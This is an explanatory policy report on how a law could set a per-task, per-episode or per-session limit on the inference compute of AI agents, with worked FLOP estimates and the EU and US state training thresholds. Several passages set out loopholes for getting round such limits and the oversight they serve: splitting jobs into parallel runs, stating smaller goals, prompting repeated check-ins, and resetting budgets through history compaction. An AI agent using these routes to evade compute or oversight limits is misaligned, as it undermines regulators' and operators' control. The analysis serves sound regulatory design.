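# Defining the query, task or agent episode as the unit of an inference compute limit

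## What a per-task compute limit counts

A per-task compute limit is a rule that caps the computing an AI system uses on one piece of work, or imposes a duty based on that amount. For example, a company might have to report every job above a certain size, or get a person's approval before letting one continue. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any of the three US states with laws on the most powerful AI models has adopted such a rule. Anyone writing one has to define a piece of work. A chatbot usually answers a question in a single run of its model. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as a file editor or a web browser to carry out a job, may run the same model hundreds of times before it finishes, and nothing in the hardware marks where one job ends and the next begins.

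Engineers count computing in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens an amount of computing to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. A per-task compute limit is then something like a cap on kilometres per trip, and nobody can apply it until someone has defined what counts as one task.

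### Current thresholds apply to training

AI law already uses compute to measure what went into training a model. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Inference is running the trained model, and inference compute is the computation this requires.

The EU has the lower of the two thresholds now in use. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class with systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page (text consolidated as of 27 July 2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission can change the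 threshold without a new act of parliament. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although people in the field expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training, according to the copy of the statute on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) page. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. Illinois followed with SB 315, which has the same threshold and effective date, though the main duties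 for large developers start a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DWT wrote that note while the bill was on its way to the governor; by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three states' laws as enacted.

None of these laws limits inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU threshold with a 2023 US federal order that President Trump has since revoked and with the UK's non-binding code, and found no obligation on inference in any of them. The state laws do impose duties after training, such as publishing a report before a model's release and promptly reporting serious incidents, but a developer falls under those duties because of the size of the training run, regardless of how long customers then run the model.

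In early December 2026, Congress had three proposals on frontier AI before it, one still a discussion draft, and had passed none of them. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three centre on a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of model evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. Part of the public dispute is about how high a threshold should be. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP.

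Training compute totals already include some inference, in the engineering sense of running a model. California counts reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The EU's cumulative figure also includes synthetic data generation, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, and this too requires running a model to produce text. Whether FLOP count therefore depends on their purpose. The totals include FLOP used to improve a model before its release but not those the same model later uses on a customer's job.

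### From tokens to FLOP

Language models handle text in tokens, which are word fragments. In one model call, the surrounding software passes the model an input and the model writes an output, one token after another. A rule of thumb converts tokens into computing:

FLOP ≈ 2 × N × (number of fresh tokens)

Here N is the number of active parameters. The factor of two covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter, since each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. Only active parameters count because many large models send each token through only part of their parameters, and the idle part adds no FLOP. Under the rule, input and output tokens each take the same number of FLOP, whatever the provider charges for them.

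Fresh tokens are those the model has to process or write in the current call. Cached tokens are those the model processed in an earlier call. The provider stored the results and reuses them, so the model doesn't repeat the 2N arithmetic for those tokens. The distinction matters for agents because each call usually starts with the same long history as the call before it.

The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to all the earlier ones, including cached tokens. Attention takes more compute as the history gets longer, and at more than a hundred thousand tokens it can take about as much as the 2N term in some model designs. An estimate from the rule is therefore best read as a lower bound. That is good enough for comparing units of work, and anyone with a token count and a parameter count can calculate it.

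### The agent loop and an example job

An agent calls its model repeatedly. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 developers' records from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, describes the loop. A user's message goes to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that runs a test. If the output is a tool request, the harness, which is the software around the model, runs the tool and appends the result to the history. The model then processes the longer history, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer and control returns to the user. The user's message directly triggers only the first call, and each later call follows from a tool's result.

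Take a developer who tells an agent that a program's date calculation fails in leap years. In the first call the model asks to search the code. In the second, with the search results in its history, it asks to open a file. Further calls read a second file, change a few lines, run the tests, find one still failing, change another line and run the tests again. The ninth call reports that the fault is gone. Suppose that the model has 100 billion active parameters, and that each call has 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. Counting fresh tokens only and leaving out attention, the sum is short:

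- Fresh tokens per call: 875 + 214 = 1,089
- One call: 2 × 10^11 × 1,089 ≈ 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP
- The task: nine such calls ≈ 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP

About five billion tasks of this size would together use 10^25 FLOP, the EU's training threshold. Ordinary work of this kind would therefore never reach a training threshold applied unchanged to single tasks, so a per-task limit needs its own scale.

The job is hypothetical. Its three token counts are medians from the records of Zhu and colleagues, each calculated separately, so a single call may not have had all three. The parameter count is an assumption. The history would grow by about a thousand tokens with every call, but the example holds it constant for simplicity.

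The nine calls in the example are a rounded mean. The agents made 8.8 calls per user task on average, but the median task took only about two, and one task in a hundred went on for 86 or more calls after the first. Token counts are also skewed. Dividing the totals in the records by the number of calls gives a mean of roughly 7,100 fresh tokens per call, against 1,089 in the example. A task with the mean number of calls and the mean tokens per call would use about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, some six times the figure above. The example therefore represents modest everyday work fairly well, but it is a poor guide to total consumption, most of which comes from the long tail of larger tasks.

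### The candidate units

A compute limit could apply to any of five units. The smallest is the model call. A task is the work done toward one stated goal, which here means all nine calls. An agent episode is a stretch of an agent's work, from the event that triggers it until the agent stops. A session is a stored conversation or workspace that keeps its history across one or more tasks. The largest unit is everything that agents do within a fixed period for one principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act.

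At the example's rate per call, the totals differ greatly between units. The session below has 9.2 tasks, the mean in the records of Zhu and colleagues. The last row treats one developer as the principal and uses the mean number of calls per developer in the same records, about 8,300 over roughly eight months.

| Unit | What falls inside it in the example | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | One input and one output | 2.2 × 10^14 |
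| Task | Nine calls that fix one fault | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| Agent episode | The same nine calls, if the agent then stops | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| Session | 9.2 tasks of the same size | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| One principal in a period | 8,300 calls over eight months | 1.8 × 10^18 |

A compute limit in a statute means very little unless the statute also names the unit it applies to. Suppose a legislature set a ceiling of 10^15 FLOP. If the ceiling applied to each model call, all nine calls in the developer's job would comply, each using about a fifth of the allowance. If it applied to the task, the agent would exceed it during the fifth call, before fixing the fault. If it applied to the developer's total use each month, the first job of the month would exceed it.

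The order from small to large holds only in typical cases, because one unit does not always fit inside the next. An agent that stops halfway to ask which of two behaviours the developer wants, then continues after the reply, has used two episodes for one task. An agent that starts on a schedule at night, fixes three unrelated faults and stops has done three tasks in one episode. The number of tasks in a session also varies widely. At least half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected held a single user task, so for those a per-session limit would have been equivalent to a per-task limit. At the 99th percentile, a session held 137 tasks, which would use 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP at the example's compute per task.

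Some units are also easier to delimit than others. Claude Code and Codex log the tokens of every model call and keep a separate log for each session, so both calls and sessions can be identified from the logs. The boundaries of a task depend on the goal, and reasonable people can disagree about whether "fix the leap-year fault" and "now do the same for time zones" are one goal or two. This makes the task the hardest unit to measure, although it is probably the one most people have in mind when they talk about how much compute an AI system uses on a job.

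### One word for two units

Engineering has no settled vocabulary for a drafter to borrow, and "request" is the clearest example. In *TraceLab*, Zhu and colleagues use "request" for a user's whole task and "step" for a single model call with the tool calls that come out of it. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, a study from the company Ant Group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use "request" for a single model call and "task" for the larger unit. When they compare their own records with *TraceLab*, they list it as holding 357,200 requests, which are steps in *TraceLab*'s terms. By *TraceLab*'s own definition, the same records hold about 40,000 requests.

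If "request" is left undefined, a limit per request could be about nine times stricter on one reading than on the other for the average task in these records. A request in *TraceLab* also differs from a task in the Ant Group study. The request starts when a user asks for something, whereas the task can also start automatically. A developer who writes "that didn't work, try again" would start a new request in *TraceLab* while still pursuing the old goal, so the mean of 8.8 calls per request may understate how many calls a goal takes.

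"Episode" and "query" are ambiguous too. Zheng and colleagues use "episode" for a group of model calls that continue the same history without a long pause, a grouping that helps engineers decide which machine should handle the next call. Such an episode can end partway through a task or span several tasks, so its boundaries don't reliably match an agent's start and stop. In everyday speech, "query" can mean the question a person types or any one of the model calls that follow from it.

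Even "inference compute", the phrase a drafter is most likely to use, can imply a unit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defines it as the compute a model uses during a single inference, and Ansari likewise treats the "inference call" as the new object of regulation. Under that definition, a duty triggered by "inference compute above 10^15 FLOP" would apply to each model call separately. An agent could make nine or nine thousand calls of the example's size without reaching the threshold.

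## Choosing a unit that fits the purpose of the limit

Drafters need to decide what the limit is for before they choose among these units. The purpose might be to catch small models that heavy inference has made as capable as large ones, to keep customers' use of a model within the amount of compute at which the developer tested it, or to flag agents that work for a long time without anyone checking on them. Each purpose calls for a different unit, and a limit written for one will often miss the cases that matter for the others.

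### Small models with heavy inference

Training thresholds assume that a model's capability depends mainly on its training compute. Heavy inference weakens that link, because the same model gets better results when it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or when software collects many of its answers and picks the best. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives the example of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 even though its training took only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

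Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times its usual inference compute would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP (the formula gives 10^26.8). Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, because the gain depends heavily on the kind of work. Many techniques also reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't improve performance.

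The unit for this purpose is the task, including all the compute the system uses on one problem. A limit on each model call, or on the whole service's total, would miss a system that makes a hundred small attempts at a problem. Ord points out that someone could use a very large amount of compute, such as 100,000 times the normal amount, on a small number of important tasks. If one task in a million got that much, the provider's total would rise by only about 10%.

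The limit also has to account for the model's size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). A flat ceiling of 10^15 FLOP per task would allow that model about 98,000 fresh tokens, against 5,000 for the 100-billion-parameter model in the leap-year job. So a flat ceiling is loosest for small models, which are the ones this purpose is about.

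### The baseline in Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a limit that depends on the model. They define "inference compute per request" as the compute that one user's request entails, separate from the compute for serving all users. Each model gets a baseline that rises with its training compute. The regulator converts any inference compute above the baseline into an equivalent amount of training compute, and if the result is over the training threshold, the model legally counts as having crossed it.

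They estimate that two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can generally replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which capability usually plateaus. But in mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude of extra inference can replace three to four of training.

Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, with an estimated inference baseline of around 10^11 FLOP. Its developer uses 10^15 FLOP. They count the excess as three orders of magnitude and treat it as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. This brings the total to 10^26 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

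From 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because more than one extra order of magnitude of training compute would already put this model above the EU threshold. But it leaves the total uncertain, because four orders of magnitude falls in the gap between their two ranges. Under Ord's formula, the same excess would bring the model close to 10^27.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it from the compute per token, and 10^11 FLOP is roughly what this model needs for one token. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per training token, and the usual recipe for spending a training budget efficiently uses about 20 training tokens per parameter. With N parameters, the sums are:

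- Training: 6 × N × 20N = 120N² = 10^24, so N ≈ 9.1 × 10^10
- One token at inference: 2N ≈ 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP
- Tokens in 10^15 FLOP: 10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^11) ≈ 5,500

The supposedly extreme use in the example is therefore a request with about 5,500 fresh tokens, counting both input and output. Going three orders of magnitude over, from 10^11 to 10^14 FLOP, takes only about 550 tokens, the length of a question and a few paragraphs of reply. On these numbers, nearly every chatbot trained with 10^24 FLOP would cross the EU threshold in ordinary use.

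The evidence for the conversion rates starts from a much larger baseline than the worked example does. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, researchers varied the number of complete attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, so a thousandfold increase means a thousand full attempts rather than a thousand tokens.

The table below applies their model to three baselines, using the token counts from the leap-year job. The last column uses Ord's factor of 0.7, at which matching ten times the training compute takes about 27 times the baseline inference.

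| Baseline | FLOP | 10^15 FLOP as a multiple of the baseline | Fresh tokens at which the model counts as a 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.8 × 10^11 | 5,500 | 27 |
| One model call (1,089 fresh tokens) | 2.0 × 10^14 | 5 | 29,000 |
| One task (nine such calls) | 1.8 × 10^15 | 0.6 | 260,000 |

The legal trigger changes by a factor of nearly 10,000 between the first row and the last. The task is probably the best baseline for agents because the measured gains come from extra work on a whole problem, but someone would have to define a normal task and update the figure as habits change.

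The conversion rate is less of a problem, though no single figure will be right for all work. Ruiloba Portilla compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens that models used to reach them, and reports that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which agrees with Ord's factor. The token counts for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, imply a somewhat lower rate. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens where the others needed 111,300, a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The gap in FLOP is probably smaller still, since a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs less compute per token.

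The rate also changes with the type of work. On a scientific programming benchmark, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but on a test of tool-using agents the smaller model gained more.

Pistillo and Villalobos call their example purely illustrative. They add that developers may not find this way around the law attractive, because heavy inference makes every use of a system more expensive. They also say that if inference can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute in mathematics and coding, a regulator would have to monitor models trained on as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP, and hundreds of those already existed.

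### Staying within the tested budget

Before release, developers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack. The result holds for the inference budget the testers allowed. Customers may later run the model at a higher budget, a problem Caparelli Piochi calls "evaluation staleness."

A limit of this kind has to use the same unit as the testers did. If they let an agent use a million tokens on each attempt at a task, then testing and actual use should be compared in tokens per task, with the same tools and a similar harness. A token count is enough, without FLOP, because the model is the same in both.

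Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call that customers can set, and that testers run dangerous-capability evaluations at the maximum budget available in deployment. Together, these proposals work for a chatbot that answers in a single call, but they leave a gap for agents because, as Caparelli Piochi notes, one agentic task can involve hundreds of calls. If a provider declares 32,000 reasoning tokens per call and testers use all of them in a single call, an agent that makes 300 such calls can use 9.6 million tokens on its task, of which the test covered about 0.3%.

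In the poster's example, a cybersecurity agent runs on a model trained below the threshold. The model looks safe when testers try it alone at a standard budget. With tools for running code and searching the web, the agent repeatedly lists a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published vulnerabilities. Each call can stay within the declared maximum even if the whole task exceeds it. A provider could close this gap by also declaring the maximum number of calls its harness will make in one task. Testers would then use the product of the two maximums.

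Caparelli Piochi also writes that agents' aggregate inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute. That can be true of all users' work combined, but hardly of a single task. To match R1's training compute using the 100-billion-parameter model from the leap-year job, an agent would have to process about 17 trillion fresh tokens, or some 58 billion in each of 300 calls.

Testers may not have to match the largest budget anyone might use. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and sometimes fall. A regulator should therefore be able to learn something about larger budgets from a test that goes past this point. But on most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peak has grown over time, and a better harness could raise it for a model already on the market, so a tested budget stays large enough only for a while.

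### Long autonomous work

The concern here is how much an agent does before anyone looks at the results, so the agent episode is the natural unit. A session is a poor substitute because its total doesn't show how much the agent did between user messages. One session in the records of Zhu and colleagues contains 137 user tasks. At nine calls per task, it comes to 1,233 calls, with a new user message about every nine calls. An agent that makes 1,233 similar calls in one stretch would have the same session total and use about the same compute, but nobody would have a reason to look until the end.

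Even with the right unit, compute is a weak measure of autonomy. If the model in the leap-year job writes a single answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP and takes no actions. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b could use about 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP, a sixth as much, to make 300 calls of the size used in that job, while searching, editing and running programs.

There is a case for regulating agents by their autonomy rather than by compute, for instance by limiting the number of actions an agent takes between human decisions. One reason is that inference can run in parallel, so an operator can split a job of 10^18 FLOP into a thousand runs of 10^15, each small enough to pass a limit that would have stopped the whole job. Ord notes that inference is much easier than training to spread over different locations. Another reason is that an agent can store the results of inference.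 If an agent spends Monday working out a detailed plan and saves it to a file, it can carry out the plan on Tuesday with very little compute. Tuesday's episode would then use almost none of its compute limit, while a limit on actions would still apply.

Parallel runs arguably get around only limits set on a narrow unit, not compute limits in general. A limit on the whole task would count the thousand runs together, if someone can link them to that task. Stored results are harder to deal with because the compute that produced them may have been used for a different task or customer.

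Counting actions also has problems. Reading a file counts the same as sending a payment, and a person who clicks "approve" without reading resets the count. An autonomy rule would also do nothing about small models that use a lot of inference compute. Ord (2025) warns in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons needs high performance on only a few tasks. A model could provide that information in one long answer, without taking any autonomous action that a regulator could count.

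Counting the actions or time since the last human decision seems a better way to flag unsupervised work than a compute limit. Compute might still be useful as a second trigger, because the company running the model can measure it without seeing what the agent's tools do. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

### Regulating a model or its use

Ord makes a more basic objection to including inference in a threshold. Ord writes that the present framework is meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model. The training total is the same for every copy of a model and known to the developer before release, whereas inference varies between customers and from hour to hour.

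Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal has this difficulty. Suppose a developer publishes the parameters of a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, and a stranger then runs it with a thousand attempts at every problem. Their rule, read literally, would put the model over the threshold. The duties would then fall on a developer who had no part in the decision and may never hear of it, and it would be too late to test the model before release. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly leave such inference out of thresholds aimed at model developers because downstream users would be the ones adopting these techniques. They add that a combined measure could still be useful in some contexts.

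One answer to Ord is that a provider who runs a model on its own servers can fix the largest budget customers may use. A regulator can then assess the model with that maximum before release, which is roughly what Caparelli Piochi's declaration would achieve. This doesn't work for models that anyone can download, and for those the poster proposes only disclosure in the model's documentation.

Alternatively, Ord suggests keeping the existing threshold and adding a lower one, for example at 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. That rule would have covered DeepSeek-R1. Ord concedes that it would be more complicated and give fewer bright lines.

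Ord's revised version, published in October 2025, omits the sentence about objects and uses and takes a milder view of the problem. In it, Ord argues that regulators needn't abandon training thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most compute behind them. Regulators could also rely more on capability tests that assume a large inference budget. EU law would allow this, since the Commission can classify a model by its capabilities, but California's SB 53 would not.

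Ruiloba Portilla's data support the milder view. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and returns to inference diminished in every period studied. A lower training threshold combined with tests at high token budgets therefore looks like a better way to catch strong small models than a per-task limit. The threshold and the tests both apply to the model itself and can take effect before release.

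The objection is much weaker against the other two purposes. Exceeding a tested budget and leaving an agent unsupervised are ways of using a model, and a law can regulate use directly, as the AI Act already does by prohibiting certain practices. A per-task limit written for these purposes would place duties on whoever sets the budget or starts the agent, regardless of the developer's training total.

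### How the EU counts training compute

After choosing a unit, a drafter still has to decide whether it includes a failed attempt or a result from last week. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer similar questions for training. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

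The European Commission's guidelines start from the purpose of the computation. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Because techniques change too quickly for a complete list, the Commission sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and uses examples to settle doubtful cases.

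If a provider generates 100 synthetic data samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed the full set to find the 10. If each sample has 1,000 fresh tokens and comes from a 100-billion-parameter model, the count is 2 × 10^16 FLOP, ten times the count for the selected samples alone. A failed data-generation experiment doesn't count, provided that the developer discards the results and only the staff learn from it. The guidelines also exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, since a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data.

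Other exemptions follow from the limit's purpose. Safety evaluations don't count, because they measure capabilities without adding to them. Exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods doesn't count either, because it benefits the finished model only through what people have learned.

Erben and colleagues would instead include computation by default only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces inputs that depend on the model's current state. During training, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from the result. The search was inference in the engineering sense, but Erben and colleagues count it because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that particular system.

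Under the same test, they exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that recital 111 lists it. They also see a practical difficulty with rejected samples. One developer may keep the best of 10 responses and another the best of 100, so the compute behind a single training example varies. The Commission's rule counts the whole batch, which is simple for a provider that kept its records. For a per-task limit, this rule is the more useful precedent of the two because it counts the compute spent on getting a result, however many attempts the system discarded.

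Fine-tuning by the original developer before release counts toward the model's total training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model later becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that passes it has to document only its own changes. A similar rule could decide when follow-up work becomes a new task, although nobody knows what fraction would be right for agents.

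The EU also lets providers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. Similar tolerances would be reasonable for inference, where the choice of unit matters far more than errors of this size.

The precedent is weakest on timing. Under Recital 111, the count stops at deployment, an event the provider controls and can date. An agent's task has no equivalent event, and the guidelines don't explain how to find one.

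## Where the count starts and where it stops

Drafters therefore have to choose which events start and end the count. They can use a goal rule, which counts until the agent has done what someone asked for and so matches the term "task" as used so far. A control rule matches "agent episode". It starts the count at the trigger, the event that sets the agent going, and stops it when the agent hands control back to a person. A context rule matches "context episode" and counts for as long as each model call continues the same history. A clock rule counts everything within a fixed period.

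The choice makes a large difference even for a short stretch of work. Take an invented log of one developer's agent, in which each entry lasts a minute or two:

| Time | What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The developer asks for a plan to fix the leap-year fault. The agent reads the code and presents one. | 3 |
| 09:53 | The developer approves the plan. The agent edits two files, then asks which of two behaviours the developer wants. | 4 |
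| 10:05 | The developer answers. The agent makes more edits and, in the last of these calls, replaces its long history with a summary. | 3 |
| 10:06 | The agent works on from the summary, runs the tests and reports that the fault is gone. | 4 |
| 10:08 | The developer asks for a release note, and the agent writes it. | 2 |
| 10:30 | A schedule starts a check for outdated libraries in a new session. | 2 |

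Assume that every call has the size used in the leap-year job, about 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP. For the context rule, assume that a pause of more than five minutes ends the unit, and for the clock rule that a new period starts on the hour. The 18 calls then divide as follows:

| Rule | Number of units | Model calls in each | FLOP in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 3 | 14, 2, 2 | 3.1 × 10^15 |
| Control | 5 | 3, 4, 7, 2, 2 | 1.5 × 10^15 |
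| Context | 4 | 7, 3, 6, 2 | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| Clock | 2 | 7, 11 | 2.4 × 10^15 |

Suppose the ceiling is 2 × 10^15 FLOP per unit, enough for nine calls. The agent complies under the control and context rules. Under the goal rule, it exceeds the ceiling on its tenth call on the fault, which writes the summary. Under the clock rule, it exceeds the ceiling on the tenth call after 10:00, which is the first call of the unrelated library check. If the developer had started ten minutes later, all 18 calls would have fallen in the same hour.

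### Following the goal

The goal rule gives the same count however often the user and the agent exchange messages, but someone has to judge when the agent has met the goal. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a Claude Code command that does this. The user types a completion condition, for example that all the tests in a folder pass, and the agent works on it without further prompts. Each time the agent stops, a small separate model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent resumes work. The small model can't run commands or open files, so its verdict depends on the evidence the agent has put into the conversation.

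The user also decides how big a goal is. One of Anthropic's examples is to work through a backlog of issues until the queue is empty. A backlog of 200 issues would count as one task, but a developer who entered the issues one by one would have 200 tasks for the same work. A company could therefore stay under a ceiling by stating smaller goals. In OpenClaw, another agent program, rewording a goal does not reset its token count, which closes a small part of this loophole.

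The largest set of records divided by goal comes from Zheng and colleagues' study of Ant Group's platform. Their two-week sample contains 11.69 million model calls, 1.42 million tasks and 948,400 sessions. The platform runs open models such as GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on more than 10,000 graphics processors. Its users have agents do coding, testing, data analysis, office work and automated operations, so the sample is broader than the coding records used so far.

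Zheng and colleagues define a task by its goal, but they don't explain how the platform's software detects that one goal has ended and another has begun. Their figures also imply two different means for calls per task. Dividing the number of calls by the number of tasks gives 8.2. But in their breakdown of tasks by structure, single-call tasks make up about 53% of tasks and 15% of calls, which implies a mean of only 3.4. One possible explanation is that many calls in the sample have no task label. If so, a per-task limit would miss those calls even on a platform that keeps task records.

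### Following control

The control rule doesn't require anyone to interpret a goal. The harness records when a trigger arrives and when the agent stops, and either the agent or the user can end the unit. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) uses this boundary for Microsoft 365 products. The unit, called a turn, runs from a user's request until control returns to the user. The Deep Research agent made an average of 9.38 model calls per turn, compared with 2.49 for Enterprise Chat. Even within one company, the records were incomplete. A third product's turn counter was empty, and a fourth product, a coding agent, logged tool use and session events instead of model calls.

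Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 to over 45 minutes, and then fell somewhat as the number of users grew.

The weakness of the control rule is that any reply starts a new count. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex work as on the simplest, so a ceiling per turn would tend to reset most often on the hardest jobs. An operator could also exploit the rule by having the agent ask "Shall I go on?" every few calls. If the limit is there to flag unsupervised work, the reset is reasonable, provided the person actually looks at what the agent has done. The reset makes no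 sense in a limit on small models with heavy inference, because a one-word reply doesn't undo the computing already done.

A statute that called this unit a "turn" would have to define the word. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, three successive model calls in one loop are three turns, but the whole loop would count as one turn in the company's autonomy study. "Session" would need a definition too. In *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling model calls, a session is the series of calls an agent makes while working on a single task, even if the user refines the task or approves an action along the way. On Ant Group's platform, by contrast, a session contains 1.5 tasks on average.

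### Following the context

Zheng and colleagues devised the context episode to manage the memory where a provider stores processed history. A new episode starts when the harness switches to another model, launches a subagent, compacts the history or rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input). It also starts when the agent has been idle for longer than a set limit. They use 300 seconds in their illustration and describe this as a grouping parameter, so the figure has no special status. When a subagent starts its own episode, its parent's episode continues.

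A provider can find these boundaries in its own records without knowing what the user wanted. The harness controls most of them, however. To compare them with the boundaries of tasks, Zheng and colleagues looked at pairs of adjacent calls and recorded whether the second call belonged to the same task and the same context episode as the first:

| | Same context episode | New context episode |
|---|---|---|
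| Same task | 80.91% | 1.66% |
| New task | 14.86% | 2.58% |

About 17% of the pairs cross from one task to another, and 85% of those stay within a context episode, so a limit per context episode would usually carry the old count into the next task. It would also sometimes reset the agent's allowance partway through a task, because 39% of the breaks between context episodes fall inside one. These mid-task breaks are only 1.66% of all pairs, but they probably matter most in long tasks, since there is little reason to compact a short history.

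These boundaries make sense for a memory manager. The provider could reuse 81% of the input tokens from earlier calls when a new task continued the same context episode, but only 45% when a task continued in a new context episode. That difference affects the cost of the next call, but not whether the agent is still working on the same problem.

Compaction is the most serious gap, because a harness can do it at any time. With Anthropic's task budgets, for example, a developer gives the model an advisory token budget for a whole agent loop, and the model receives a running countdown. If the harness compacts the history, Anthropic's server keeps no record of the tokens already spent, so the countdown restarts at the full amount unless the harness passes on the remainder. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, four such resets would let an agent use up to 640,000 tokens before the countdown ran out.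 The agent software in Docker's *Budget* avoids this by continuing its count through compaction, and it also counts the calls that write the summaries.

### Following the clock

The clock rule is the easiest to apply because whoever writes the limit sets the period, and anyone with timestamps can check it. But, as in the invented log, it combines unrelated jobs and splits any job that runs past the end of a period. An agent that starts shortly before the hour gets two allowances for the same work.

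Elapsed time also includes a lot of waiting. On Ant Group's platform, 46% of tasks were serial, with calls that followed one another in a single chain. Zheng and colleagues found that in 12.0% of these serial tasks, one pause took up more than half the time from the start of the first call to the end of the last. The tasks with such a pause accounted for 41% of the total duration of all serial tasks. People weren't the only cause of these pauses, since in 59% of them the agent had called a command tool, which it might use to run a set of tests.

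Other records show even more idle time. In *Idleness is Relative* (2026), which compares three sets of agent records, gaps of more than two seconds make up 99% of the time between calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers a day's records from three deployed agents, whose sessions also spent far more time idle than working. For Microsoft's Deep Research, Arya and colleagues found that inference took up only 5.6% of the time a session's history would stay in memory.

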